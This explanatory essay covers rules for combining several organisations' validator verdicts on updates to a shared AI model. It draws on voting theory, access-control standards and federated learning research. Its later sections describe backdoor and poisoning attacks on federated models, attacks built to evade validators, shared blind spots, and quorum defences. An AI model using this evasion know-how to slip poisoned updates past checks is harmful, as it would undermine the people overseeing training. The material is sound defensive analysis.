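# Combining several stakeholders' validators into one rule for admitting model updates

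## How several parties' checks decide whether a shared model changes

An admission rule combines the results of several organisations' checks into one decision about whether to change an AI model they own and train together. Each organisation runs its own automatic check on every proposed change. One organisation's check may pass a change that another's rejects, and because there is only one model, the decision will then go against at least one organisation.

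A neural network computes its outputs using millions or billions of numerical weights, which are adjusted during training. A model update is one such adjustment, and adding it to the old weights produces a new model. Because most weights affect many tasks, an update that improves translation may also change how the model rates loan applicants, so an organisation with no interest in translation may still want to check it.

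Organisations that cannot pool their data can still train one model by federated learning. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a server, which combines the updates, often by averaging, into the next version. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) uses the example of hospitals that build a diagnostic model this way under rules they agree on before training. The hospitals cannot see how the server combines their updates, and the server cannot see the patients' data, so each hospital attaches a cryptographic proof that its update meets the agreed rule, without revealing the data behind it. The server verifies the proof and either admits the update or skips it. If the admitted updates do not meet the agreed participation requirement, the server aborts the round.

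PoCoFL makes a federation's rules verifiable "but does not choose them". It starts from a policy that the members have already agreed on. The harder case is when each member brings its own policy. A proposer (such as the server or a member) puts forward an update. Each member's validator, an automatic check run on that member's behalf, tests the model that would result and returns a verdict. The admission rule then combines the verdicts. If it admits the update, the new weights replace the old ones. Otherwise, the current model stays in use without needing any votes.

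### A cooperative with three constraints

*Towards Value-Constrained Credit Assignment in Fully Delegated AI Cooperatives* (Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a cooperative whose members pool data and computing power to build a shared AI service. A software agent represents each member in training. One member bars any military use of the model, another bars its use for scoring insurance risks, and a third requires it to treat demographic groups fairly.

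Yoon's proposal works on gradients. A gradient is a list with one entry per weight, showing how the model's error on some data would change if that weight moved slightly; training moves the weights the opposite way. At step $t$, member $i$'s agent computes the gradient $\nabla L_i(\theta^t)$ of its own error at the current weights $\theta^t$ and passes it through a filter $\mathcal{F}_i$ that applies the member's value profile $v_i$:

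$$\tilde g_i = \mathcal{F}_i(\nabla L_i(\theta^t), v_i)$$

The filter might be a set of written rules, a projection that removes forbidden directions, or a model that has learned from the member's past preferences. The cooperative then adds up whatever survives, with $\eta$ as the size of the step:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta \sum_i \tilde g_i$$

The purpose is to pay members fairly. Each member earns credit for the improvement that its filtered gradient alone would bring, so a member whose gradient the filter removes entirely earns nothing. Yoon offers this as a framework and reports no experiments.

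Each filter screens only its owner's gradient. Suppose the member that rejects insurance scoring removes everything useful for risk scoring from its own contribution. Another member, with no such objection, trains on medical claims, and its gradient is added to the sum unfiltered. The shared model still learns to score insurance risk. Even if every member filtered every gradient, contributions that pass individually could together exceed a member's limit. For example, suppose the fairness member tolerates a gap of up to 5 percentage points between groups' error rates, and the gap is now 3. Two contributions that each widen it by 1.5 points would both pass, because either one alone brings the gap to 4.5. If their effects add, the two together bring it to 6.

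So somebody has to check the combined update, and then the members need a way to combine their verdicts on it. Yoon's framework has no rule for what happens when one member's check passes a combined update and another's rejects it. Yoon expects training to settle in a region that the members' values allow, or in some compromise.

### Validators and the four rules

A validator consists of a score and a threshold. Write $\theta'$ for the model that would result from the update. Member $i$'s validator computes a score $s_i(\theta')$ and compares it with a limit $\tau_i$:

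$$x_i = 1 \text{ (pass) if } s_i(\theta') \le \tau_i, \qquad x_i = 0 \text{ (reject) otherwise}$$

In the cooperative, the military score might be the share of a fixed set of targeting tasks that the model completes. The insurance score might be how well the model predicts claims from personal records, and the fairness score might be the widest gap in error rates between groups. A validator's acceptable set is all the models it would pass. Some validators compare the new model with the current one instead of holding it to a fixed limit. George and colleagues' hospitals, for instance, may cap how much a contribution reduces performance on earlier tasks. Such a validator's acceptable set changes each time the current model changes.

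A score only approximates what its owner cares about. A validator can pass a model that breaks the constraint, which leads to a false admission if the rule then admits the update. It can also reject a model that breaks no constraint, which may lead to a wrongful refusal. George and colleagues note that a cap on update size, a common check in federated learning, lets through harmful updates that stay under the cap.

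An admission rule is a function from verdicts to a decision. With $x_M$, $x_I$ and $x_F$ for the verdicts of the military, insurance and fairness validators, four rules cover most of what people propose:

- Unanimity admits the update when $x_M + x_I + x_F = 3$.
- Majority admits it when $x_M + x_I + x_F \ge 2$. The number of passes that an update needs is the quorum, so unanimity is the same rule with a quorum of three.
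- Weighted voting gives each member a weight $w_i$ and admits the update when $w_M x_M + w_I x_I + w_F x_F \ge q$, where the quorum $q$ is now an amount of weight.
- The per-constraint veto needs one more input. Let $a_i = 1$ if the update affects member $i$'s constraint, and $a_i = 0$ if it does not. The rule refuses the update when some member has $a_i = 1$ and $x_i = 0$, and otherwise admits it.

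A veto lets one party refuse an update even if all the others accept it. Under unanimity, every party can veto an update on any grounds, whereas a per-constraint veto covers only the subject its holder is responsible for.

The table shows the result of each rule for every pattern of verdicts. The weights, chosen only for illustration, are 0.5 for the military member, 0.3 for the insurance member and 0.2 for the fairness member, and the quorum is 0.6.

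| Verdicts | Unanimity | Majority | Weighted | Per-constraint veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | admit | admit | admit | admit |
| Only military rejects | refuse | admit | refuse (0.5) | refuse if the update affects military use |
| Only insurance rejects | refuse | admit | admit (0.7) | refuse if the update affects insurance scoring |
| Only fairness rejects | refuse | admit | admit (0.8) | refuse if the update affects fairness |
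| Two or three reject | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse if the update affects a rejecting member's constraint |

A validator may reject an update that doesn't affect its constraint if the current model is already over the limit. For example, if the fairness gap is 7 points and the limit is 5, the fairness validator rejects every update that leaves the gap above 5, including one that only improves translation. That rejection blocks the translation update under unanimity but does not count under the per-constraint veto.

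Real designs mix these parts. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) defines a rule for a panel of evaluators with a quorum $k$, a rejection threshold $r$, and a list of veto holders that depends on the class of change. The rule rejects a change if any veto holder or at least $r$ evaluators reject it. Otherwise, it approves the change if at least $k$ evaluators approve and escalates it if fewer do. For three evaluators, $k = 3$ and $r = 1$ give unanimity, and $k = 2$ and $r = 2$ with no veto holders give majority. Assigning veto holders by class of change comes close to the per-constraint veto. The rule counts all evaluators equally, so unequal weights would need an extension.

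Some federated learning systems have participants vote on updates. Direct comparisons of voting rules on one shared model are less common. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) reports one in which unanimity, majority and a veto each failed.

### Verdicts other than pass and reject

With three validators, a majority rule never needs to escalate if all three return a verdict. It does need to escalate if one passes the update, one rejects it and the third returns nothing. A validator may return nothing because its test server is down, or because the update lies outside anything it measures and neither "pass" nor "reject" is quite true. The four rules above do not cover these cases without being extended.

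Computer security systems have combined decisions from several policies for years. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is an industry standard for deciding who may open which record or use which service. Several policies can apply to one request, much as several validators can check one update, and each returns one of four values: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (the policy does not cover this request) or Indeterminate (an error prevented an answer). A combining algorithm merges these values into one decision. For example, "deny overrides" rejects the request if any policy returns Deny, while "permit overrides" allows it if any policy returns Permit.

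For example, an update might retrain the cooperative's model on legal texts. The fairness validator passes it, the insurance validator returns NotApplicable, and the military validator crashes. The permit-overrides rule yields Permit because one pass is enough. The deny-overrides rule yields Indeterminate because the crashed validator might have returned Deny. The software that enforces decisions has a separate setting for such cases. It refuses the update if it is "deny-biased", which means it requires an explicit Permit, and admits the update if it is "permit-biased", which means it blocks only an explicit Deny. The same three validator results can therefore lead to admission or refusal, depending on the combining rule and the enforcement setting.

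XACML also has two algorithms that always return a definite answer. "Deny unless permit" refuses unless at least one policy permits, and "permit unless deny" admits unless at least one policy denies. When no validator permits or denies, for example because all three answer NotApplicable, the first refuses the update and the second admits it. The per-constraint veto, as defined above, behaves like "permit unless deny", so it can admit an update that no member has endorsed. A cooperative that wants to prevent this has to add a quorum.

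Deciding how a combining rule should count errors is harder than it looks. In *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2008) examined an earlier version of XACML, in which deny overrides counted any error as a Deny when it combined whole policies. In their example, one policy permits the request. The other contains a rule that could only deny, which does not apply, and a rule that could only permit, which produces an error. The algorithm denied the request even though no applicable rule could have denied it. Li and colleagues attributed this to the use of a single error value for too many different situations. The 2017 text of version 3.0 splits that value according to what the broken check could have returned (only Deny, only Permit, or either), and its revised deny overrides returns Permit in the same case. OASIS's *XACML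 v4.0*, a draft from 2024, removes the old algorithms and lets users define their own.

Parties to a shared model can exploit how the rule treats a validator that gives no answer. If no answer counts as a rejection, a member can block any update by leaving its server switched off. If it counts as a pass, a proposer gains from an update that crashes a rival's validator.

OASIS recommends refusing by default when no policy matches and the result is NotApplicable, because the same web address can be written in many forms. A policy that recognises only some of them returns NotApplicable for the rest, and a system that treats NotApplicable as permission lets those requests in. The per-constraint veto has the same weakness in $a_i$, the test of whether an update affects a constraint. An update that improves insurance scoring in a way the test does not recognise goes through with no veto available.

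Even "everyone agrees" and "most agree" are ambiguous. Suppose one validator passes an update and the other two return NotApplicable. Under what Li and colleagues call weak consensus, the update would be admitted because at least one validator passes it and none rejects it. Their strong consensus requires every validator to pass the update, so it would report a conflict. Their weak majority rule would admit the update because passes outnumber rejections, one to zero. Their strong permit majority rule would refuse it because only one of the three validators passes it, and the rule requires more than half.

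A party may also have an answer and withhold it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models consensus bodies whose members can support a proposal, veto it or stand aside, and in this model a proposal can pass without active support. If a rule records both a crash and a decision to stand aside as "no answer", the difference between them is lost.

### Evidence or refusal of consent

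A plain rejection is also ambiguous, because it could express a preference or a judgment about which alternative is better. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of voting. In the first, votes express preferences that need no further explanation, and the aim is to find a compromise. In the second, some alternatives really are better than others, each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones are, and the aim is to recover the truth. The overview *Jury theorems* calls the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind mathematical arguments for the wisdom of crowds.

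If the validators' results are treated as evidence of whether an update complies, passes can outweigh a lone rejection. Suppose all three members care about fairness and all three validators test for it. Each validator is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and before the tests the update is as likely to comply as not. Two validators pass it and one rejects it. The chance of that particular pattern is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$ if the update complies and $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.032$ if it does not, so the probability that the update complies and the rejection is wrong is $0.128 / 0.160 = 0.8$.

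Conitzer and Sandholm prove that, without the independence assumption, every voting rule is the best way to interpret the evidence under some pattern of errors. So anyone who defends an admission rule as good inference must also state how they assume the validators err.

This arithmetic does not apply to the member that rejects insurance scoring. Only its validator measures insurance scoring, so passes from the military and fairness validators carry no information about it. Even if the other members did measure it, they might agree that the update makes the model better at scoring risk and not object. Yoon writes of updates that members "would not endorse", which describes a lack of consent rather than a mistake that more votes could correct.

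A single rejection often contains both a factual finding and a refusal. When the insurance validator rejects an update, it reports that the score is over the limit, which may be false. The rejection also expresses the member's refusal to take part in a model over that limit. A second measurement can overturn the finding but does not affect the refusal.

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a protocol meant to exclude objections based only on preference. An objection from one of its software modules counts only if it names a concrete, checkable technical issue. The objection then stands until that module withdraws it or acknowledges a documented rebuttal, and a proposal fails if it isn't accepted within a fixed number of rounds. A module that names a checkable issue and never withdraws the objection or acknowledges a rebuttal can therefore block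 a proposal as surely as if it had an unconditional veto. In the cooperative, the military member could easily meet the protocol's standard by objecting that the update raised the targeting score from 1% to 4%, which anyone can check, even though the objection also depends on a 2% limit that the member chose.

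## The case for requiring every validator to pass

### Consent

The classic argument for unanimity was originally about taxes. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell asked when a state may charge people for something they do not want. He called it "a blatant injustice" to make someone help pay for an activity that does nothing for their interests or runs against them (quoted in DBx 2017). His essay, published in English as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958), primarily proposes a method for reaching whatever justice is attainable, and only secondarily a principle of what a just tax would be.

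*The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso 2026) describes Wicksell's proposal that parliament vote on each new expenditure together with the tax to pay for it, and adopt the package only if all or nearly all members approve. Anyone the package left worse off could refuse it. Wicksell rejected the alternative, a benevolent planner who works out the best budget for everybody, because the planner would already have to know what citizens want.

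Members of an AI cooperative contribute data and computing power. Suppose a cooperative has three members, and two outvote the third, which rejects insurance scoring. The third member has then in effect contributed to a use it rejects, because its data helped train the model that now prices people's insurance. The other two can't tell how strongly it objects. Under Wicksell's procedure, they would need its agreement.

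Wicksell thought unanimity was fair only if people started with a just distribution of wealth, since consent from someone in need means little. Unanimity could never produce that distribution, because those who stood to lose would refuse. Filoso points out that 16 US states now require a supermajority to raise taxes, and that these rules keep Wicksell's veto but drop his condition about wealth. A cooperative has the same problem with its first model. If that model can already complete targeting tasks when the military objector joins, any member whose validator rejects the repair can block the removal of those abilities. This is one form of the political scientist Douglas Rae's objection that unanimity favours inaction.

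Wicksell also gave up strict unanimity in practice. According to the reference entry *Wicksell, Knut*, he fell back on three quarters or seven eighths of the votes because full agreement would take too much effort to reach. In a cooperative of three, both fractions still require all three members. The others can overrule one member only once the cooperative has four members under the three-quarters rule, or eight under the seven-eighths rule.

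### Two costs and a quorum

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned Wicksell's trade-off into a theory of voting rules in their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* takes the position of one person in a group of $N$ who must choose how many members, $K$, have to agree before the group acts. That person expects two kinds of cost. External costs $C(K)$ come from decisions that others make against the person's interests. Decision costs $D(K)$ are the time and effort of reaching agreement. The best quorum minimises their sum:

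$$K^* = \arg\min_{1 \le K \le N} \; [\,C(K) + D(K)\,]$$

External costs are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order repairs to their own street at the town's expense. Each resident gets most of the benefit and pays a small part of the bill, so the town spends far too much on streets. The equivalent in a cooperative is a rule that lets any member admit any update that helps its own product. As $K$ rises, fewer decisions go against any given member, and at $K = N$ external costs reach zero, since nobody knowingly agrees to a change that harms them.

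Decision costs, by contrast, rise as more members must agree, and they rise steeply near unanimity. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, attributes this to bargaining power. When a proposal needs only some of the members, the others can replace anyone who asks for too much. When it needs all of them, each member has a monopoly on their own essential consent and can hold out for most of the gain. The chapter's practical example is a zoning rule in some American towns that lets the owners of a fifth of the nearby property block a change of use. Getting consent from 80% of owners is much easier than getting it from all of them.

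In an invented example, a member of the three-party cooperative expects annual external costs of $60,000, $25,000 and $0 under quorums of one, two and three, and decision costs of $2,000, $5,000 and $20,000. The totals are $62,000, $30,000 and $20,000, so this member prefers unanimity. If hard bargaining raised the decision cost of unanimity to $40,000, a quorum of two would be cheapest.

Buchanan and Tullock's calculation doesn't favour a simple majority, and they see little difference between requiring 51% and 49%. But they expect people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could severely harm them, and their main example is a change to property rights. For such decisions, the external-cost curve stays high until almost everyone has to agree. The curve probably has the same shape for a member that holds a constraint against military use. Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* argues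 that decision costs are the only rational ground for departing from unanimity.

Automation lets three validators test an update without a meeting, but it does little to reduce strategic bargaining, which was Buchanan and Tullock's main concern. Fixing a validator's limit in advance prevents bargaining over each verdict. The validator's owner can still bargain when setting the limit, or set it so low that no update passes.

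Under a unanimity rule, an update that harms some members can still pass if the winners compensate the losers. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, a factory's smoke dirties the neighbourhood, and everyone could agree to a scheme that taxes the residents and pays the factory to fit a filter. If no such scheme could win everyone's agreement, even with free and effortless bargaining, they conclude that the smoke was not doing enough harm to justify the filter. Yoon's cooperative divides revenue according to each member's accumulated contribution, and members could shift part of it to an objector. A member with a moral objection may turn down any sum, and by this test the update is then unjustified, however much the others stood to gain.

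The theory also fits a cooperative less well because Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choosing a rule cannot predict which side of future votes they will be on, so everyone weighs the same risks and can agree on a quorum. The military objector can predict that it will be in the minority whenever an update improves targeting, and its external costs under a quorum of two may be enormous while the other members' are small. The three members would therefore calculate different values of $K^*$. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable and one of them starts with a clear advantage. They also assume that the choice of rule has to be unanimous, so a member with a lot to fear can refuse to join unless updates also require unanimity.

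### Meeting one constraint does not meet another

Unanimity also has a defence that does not depend on anyone's costs. Write $A_M$, $A_I$ and $A_F$ for the sets of models that satisfy the military, insurance and fairness constraints. A model satisfies all three only if it lies in

$$A_M \cap A_I \cap A_F$$

If each validator accurately tests its own constraint, requiring unanimity admits exactly the models that satisfy every constraint. A quorum of two also admits models that satisfy only two of them. For example, a model that treats demographic groups equally and refuses all insurance work may still plan air strikes, and improving its fairness score would not prevent this.

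The argument applies only if the members meant their limits to be fixed. If the fairness member would accept a gap of 6 points in return for a much better translator, then its 5-point limit was negotiable, and it makes sense to weigh gains against losses. If a member would have stayed out of the cooperative rather than see its limit broken, gains elsewhere can't make up for breaking it.

A per-constraint veto would protect the same intersection only if it always identified every constraint an update affects. Unanimity doesn't require identifying them, but it can block harmless updates, such as the earlier one that only improved translation.

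### What unanimity does to errors

The argument so far assumes that validators are accurate. Real validators pass some harmful updates and reject some harmless ones. Requiring every validator to pass can then have a further benefit if several of them look for the same harm, because one may catch a harmful update that another misses.

Let each of $n$ validators pass a harmful update with probability $a$ and reject a harmless one with probability $b$, and let their errors be independent. Unanimity admits a harmful update only if every validator misses the harm, so the probabilities multiply:

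$$P(\text{false admission}) = a^n$$

A harmless update gets through only if all $n$ validators pass it, which happens with probability $(1-b)^n$. Otherwise the rule refuses it:

$$P(\text{wrongful refusal}) = 1 - (1-b)^n$$

With $n = 3$, $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, the probability of false admission is $0.10^3 = 0.1\%$, and the probability of wrongful refusal is $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14.3\%$. The same values of $a$ and $b$ give the following probabilities for other numbers of validators.

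| Validators | Harmful update admitted | Harmless update refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 40.1% |

Whether requiring unanimity is worthwhile depends on how common harmful updates are and how much damage each kind of error does. Suppose 20 updates in every 1,000 are harmful. A single validator would admit 2 of them on average and wrongly refuse 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Three validators under unanimity would admit an average of 0.02 harmful updates and refuse about 140 harmless ones. The cooperative would avoid roughly 2 false admissions but make 91 more wrongful refusals, so unanimity is worthwhile if a false admission does more than about 46 times the damage of a wrongful refusal. A false admission could easily do that much damage if the model might then help to plan attacks, but probably not if it might only translate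 a little worse.

The last row of the table, in which ten validators together miss one harmful update in ten billion, is not credible because it assumes that their errors are independent. Validators often share test questions, software or a supplier, and those that do miss some of the same harmful updates.

Suppose each validator still misses 10% of harmful updates, but half of those misses come from a blind spot common to all three. Then 5% of harmful updates get past everyone. For the remaining 95%, each validator misses independently with probability $0.05/0.95 = 0.053$, and the probability of a false admission becomes

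$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501$$

If the validators share a blind spot covering 5% of harmful updates, the three together admit 5.0% of harmful updates, about fifty times the rate for independent validators. Adding more validators with the same blind spot cannot bring that rate below 5%. Even if the blind spot covered only 1% of harmful updates, the three together would admit 1.1%. In the extreme case, three validators that always err together are equivalent to one validator, with 10% false admissions and 5% wrongful refusals. Correlation therefore removes both the benefit of unanimity, which is fewer false admissions, and its drawback, which is more wrongful refusals.

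*Cortex-FL* (2026) describes a federated learning system in which voters' checks are partly independent. Each voter tests the candidate model and the round's baseline on its own local data. Voting is by commit-reveal, meaning that voters submit sealed votes and open them later, so nobody can copy an earlier vote. But every participant runs the same evaluation routine from an agreed software package, so a flaw in that routine would mislead all of them at once, despite their local data and sealed votes.

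The formula $a^n$ also requires every validator to check for the same problem, which isn't the case in the cooperative with three different constraints. If an update breaks only the insurance constraint, only the insurance validator checks for that. The other two will pass the update unless they reject it by mistake, so with the same error rates the probability of a false admission is $0.10 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.09$, or 9%, rather than 0.1%. Wrongful refusals stay at 14.3%, because any of the three can still reject a harmless update. Where each member guards its own constraint, unanimity ensures that every constraint is checked, but it adds almost nothing to the reliability of each check. A cooperative that wants both would need several validators per constraint.

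### Owners who rely on each other's checks

The error rates $a$ and $b$ also depend on where owners set their thresholds, and owners may set them differently once they know that the rule requires unanimity. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studied this problem in juries. In its model, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and a larger jury can convict the innocent more often. This differs from the common assumption that a unanimous jury convicts fewer innocent defendants but acquits more guilty ones.

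In their model, a strategic juror considers when their vote matters. If a conviction needs every vote, it matters only when all the other jurors vote to convict. In that case the others presumably saw evidence of guilt, so a juror whose own evidence points to innocence has reason to distrust it and votes to convict. But the others may be reasoning in the same way.

For an admission rule, "convict" becomes "admit", and convicting an innocent person becomes a false admission. A validator is software and does no such reasoning, but its owner can. Take three owners whose tests are each right 70% of the time, with harmful and harmless updates equally common and both errors equally costly. One owner's test warns of harm. If the other two report honestly and both pass the update, two tests out of three favour it, and the probability that it is harmless is

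$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} = 0.7$$

So the owner does better to ignore its warning. If everyone always did so, though, a pass would carry no information and ignoring warnings would stop making sense. The stable point lies in between, where each owner passes an update despite a warning with some probability $\sigma$. A harmful update then gets a pass from each owner with probability $h = 0.3 + 0.7\sigma$, and a harmless one with probability $s = 0.7 + 0.3\sigma$. An owner with a warning gains nothing from switching either way when

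$$0.7 \, h^{\,n-1} = 0.3 \, s^{\,n-1}$$

Solving this gives $\sigma = 0.31$ for three owners and $\sigma = 0.65$ for six.

| Owners | How they respond to a warning | Harmful update admitted | Harmless update refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | always reject | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 3 | ignore 31% of warnings | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| 6 | always reject | 0.07% | 88.2% |
| 6 | ignore 65% of warnings | 18.6% | 48.5% |

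Going from three owners to six nearly eliminates false admissions if the owners are honest, but increases them if the owners are strategic. Under a quorum of four out of six, no owner would gain by ignoring a warning. This rule would do better on both counts, admitting 7.0% of harmful updates and refusing 25.6% of harmless ones.

An owner would act on this reasoning by raising its limit $\tau_i$, so that scores that used to count as warnings now pass. It may do this without thinking of it as strategy, simply because it notices that its rejections are often the only ones, that the other members complain, and that they have good tests too. With three independent validators, the owners could loosen their limits until each missed about 46% of harmful updates before unanimity became worse than a single validator that misses 10%, since $0.46^3$ is about 0.10. Sealing the votes doesn't prevent this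 loosening, because an owner can reason about what the others' passes would mean without seeing them.

Members are tempted to discount their own validator's warning only when other validators test for the same thing. The insurance member has the only validator that measures insurance scoring, so it has no reason to discount that validator's warning. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's objection therefore counts against unanimity as a way of reducing error through repeated checks, but it doesn't affect the arguments from consent and from separate constraints.

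*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that the original model left out two features of real juries, mistrials and discussion before the vote. Many juries must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and if they cannot agree, another jury may hear the case. A vote to acquit can then also decide the case when all the other jurors want to acquit, and in that situation the defendant is probably innocent. With discussion, jurors can tell each other what they believe, so they have less need to infer it from the voting rule. Coughlan found general conditions under which adding either feature makes it rational to vote honestly, and showed that unanimity then performs better than any alternative rule.

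Most admission rules have no equivalent of a mistrial. When every validator must pass, one rejection keeps the current model, just as one vote to acquit frees the defendant in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury model. A cooperative could add a third outcome by permanently refusing an update only when every validator rejects it and retesting it when they disagree. It would have to limit the number of attempts, because each one gives a harmful update another chance to pass. If three validators together admit a harmful update 0.1% of the time and their errors are independent across attempts, ten attempts raise the chance to about 1%.

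Owners could also compare scores before returning their verdicts, but they may not do so candidly. An owner that badly wants an update has a reason to keep quiet about a worrying result, because under unanimity one alarmed colleague can block the update. Feddersen raised a similar doubt about juries in an interview with Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, where he said that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less than some people had thought.

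Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. They put people into groups of three or six, gave each person private information about which of two states was true, and had the groups decide by majority or by unanimity, with or without discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But contrary to the prediction for group decisions, groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

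These results are compatible because people can vote strategically without doing it enough to ruin the rule. Under unanimity, a small difference in individual behaviour makes a large difference to the group's decision. In the six-owner example above, suppose each owner ignores half of its warnings instead of 65%. A harmful update then gets each pass with probability 0.65 instead of 0.76, and the chance that it gets all six falls from 18.6% to 7.5%.

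The experiment studied people in a laboratory. Organisations that adjust their thresholds over months, with every past verdict on record, might come closer to the strategic prediction. A cooperative can check its own members by mixing known harmful updates into the ones it tests and recording how many each validator passes. If validators became more lenient, this would be hard to detect from the combined decisions for a long time, because three validators that had each gone from missing 10% of harmful updates to missing 30% would together still admit only 2.7% of them.

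## The case for a majority or a quorum

When an update needs every pass, one bad validator can stop all training. A rule that admits an update on a single pass has the opposite weakness, because one captured validator could then let anything through. A quorum in between can guard against both. Suppose up to $f$ of the $n$ validators are faulty or hostile. The number of passes an update needs, $k$, should then satisfy

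$$f < k \le n - f$$

The first inequality stops the bad validators from admitting an update on their own, and the second lets the sound validators admit one without them. Both can hold only if fewer than half of the validators are bad. In a cooperative of three with one bad validator, the quorum must be two.

### Voting on poisoned models

Several federated learning systems use quorums against participants who sabotage the shared model. A common form of sabotage is a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify inputs the attacker chooses but behave normally on everything else, so ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal it. The server often can't inspect individual contributions, because many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update.

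*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has participants test the combined model. In each round, the server picks validating clients at random and sends them the new model along with a history of recently accepted ones. Each client runs all of these models on its private data and measures, for every class of image, how often each model misses that class and how often it wrongly assigns other images to it. If the latest change in these error rates is an outlier compared with earlier changes, the client votes to reject. The server discards the new model if at least $q$ clients reject it. Private data helps because an attacker can make a backdoored model look normal on the attacker's own images but cannot check how it behaves on everyone else's.

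Since $q$ counts rejections, $n - q + 1$ passes are enough for admission. Hostile clients can lie in both directions, by passing poisoned models and by rejecting clean ones. With $n_M$ of them, $q$ must be above $n_M$ and no higher than $n - n_M$, which is the inequality above seen from the other side. Honest clients also make mistakes, because each has little data and some have hardly any examples of a given class. Andreina and colleagues allow for this with a single error share. It is clearer to separate the share $m$ of honest clients that miss a poisoned model from the share $r$ that reject a clean one:

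$$n_M + r\,(n - n_M) < q \le (1 - m)(n - n_M)$$

In their experiments, up to half of the validators missed an attack designed to evade the check. From this they estimate that ten validators can tolerate fewer than 3.33 hostile ones. That estimate is slightly generous because it ignores false alarms and the quorum $q$ must be a whole number. With three hostile validators, $q$ must be at least 4, but half of the seven honest validators is only 3.5. With two hostile validators, $q = 4$ works and leaves room for one honest false alarm.

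The experiments used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs, shared among 100 clients) and FEMNIST (handwritten characters, shared among 3,550). In each round, ten clients trained and ten validated. A single attacker tried to make the CIFAR-10 model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, and the FEMNIST model misread one whole class of characters as another.

With $q = 5$ and a history of about 20 models, the clients caught every poisoned update on both datasets. They wrongly refused 2.1% to 2.9% of clean updates on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the server alone checked CIFAR-10 models on its own data, it also caught every poisoned update but wrongly refused 11.4% to 19.3% of clean ones. The vote's advantage over a single validator in this test was therefore fewer wrongful refusals. The vote also helped against the evasive attack. The server alone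 missed a third of those updates in two of the three data splits, while the clients missed 11% in one split and none in the other two.

Varying $q$ from 3 to 9 showed that 5 to 7 worked best on CIFAR-10. With ten client votes and $q = 7$, four passes are enough to admit an update. When the history held about ten past models instead of 20, every attack on FEMNIST got through because too few clients detected a problem. All the clients ran the same check with the same setting, so they shared a blind spot that no reasonable quorum could fix. The perfect detection rates also come from only 15 attacks, three in each of five runs, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 18%.

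### Later systems

*FedReview* (2024) moved the vote from the combined model to individual updates. Randomly chosen reviewers test the updates on their own data, rank them by performance, and estimate how many are poisoned. A majority vote then decides which updates to remove.

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) removes the central server and has all clients use the same test. Each client trains a candidate "judge", a small model that learns what normal training looks like from 45 statistics about how gradients change. The clients choose one judge by encrypted ballot, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Every client then runs each update through the winning judge and votes on whether to admit it. An update needs more than 50% of the votes to be admitted.

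In tests on telling cats from dogs, with a quarter of the clients mislabelling some of their dog pictures, the judge caught 95% to 100% of poisoned updates from the sixth pass through the data onwards. The shared model's accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% of clients malicious. However, the judge's F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned updates caught with the share of flagged updates that are poisoned, was mostly 70% to 75%. At that score, if the judge caught nearly every poisoned update, about four in ten of the updates it flagged were honest.

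FIDELIS's vote on updates protects against clients that lie about the judge's verdict, but it does little about the judge's own mistakes, since every honest client repeats the same verdict. In the vote that chooses the judge, clients test the candidates only on clean data, where a good judge should raise no alarm, so a judge that never raises an alarm would pass the test perfectly.

In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) tried to make dishonest votes provable. A public ledger determines which four to six validators check each update, so participants cannot choose their own. Each validator compares the update's size and direction with the median of the other updates it holds, then publishes its vote and the numbers behind it. Anyone can recompute the size comparison, but checking the direction requires the updates themselves, so a participant whose update fails can challenge the vote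 and force the validator to disclose its inputs. A validator whose vote contradicts its evidence is permanently removed. The rule then admits an update if more than half of the remaining votes, weighted by each validator's reputation, are in favour.

When nine of 20 participants voted to reject everything, PoCQ removed all nine and no honest participants. With four attackers among 20 participants and unevenly spread data, it excluded 39% of poisoned updates on average over five kinds of attack, and 1.1% of honest ones. It caught more than 90% of updates with added noise or a reversed direction, but none from an attack built to stay within the normal range. An earlier system, LBFL, excluded 58% of poisoned updates, but also 76.5% of honest ones.

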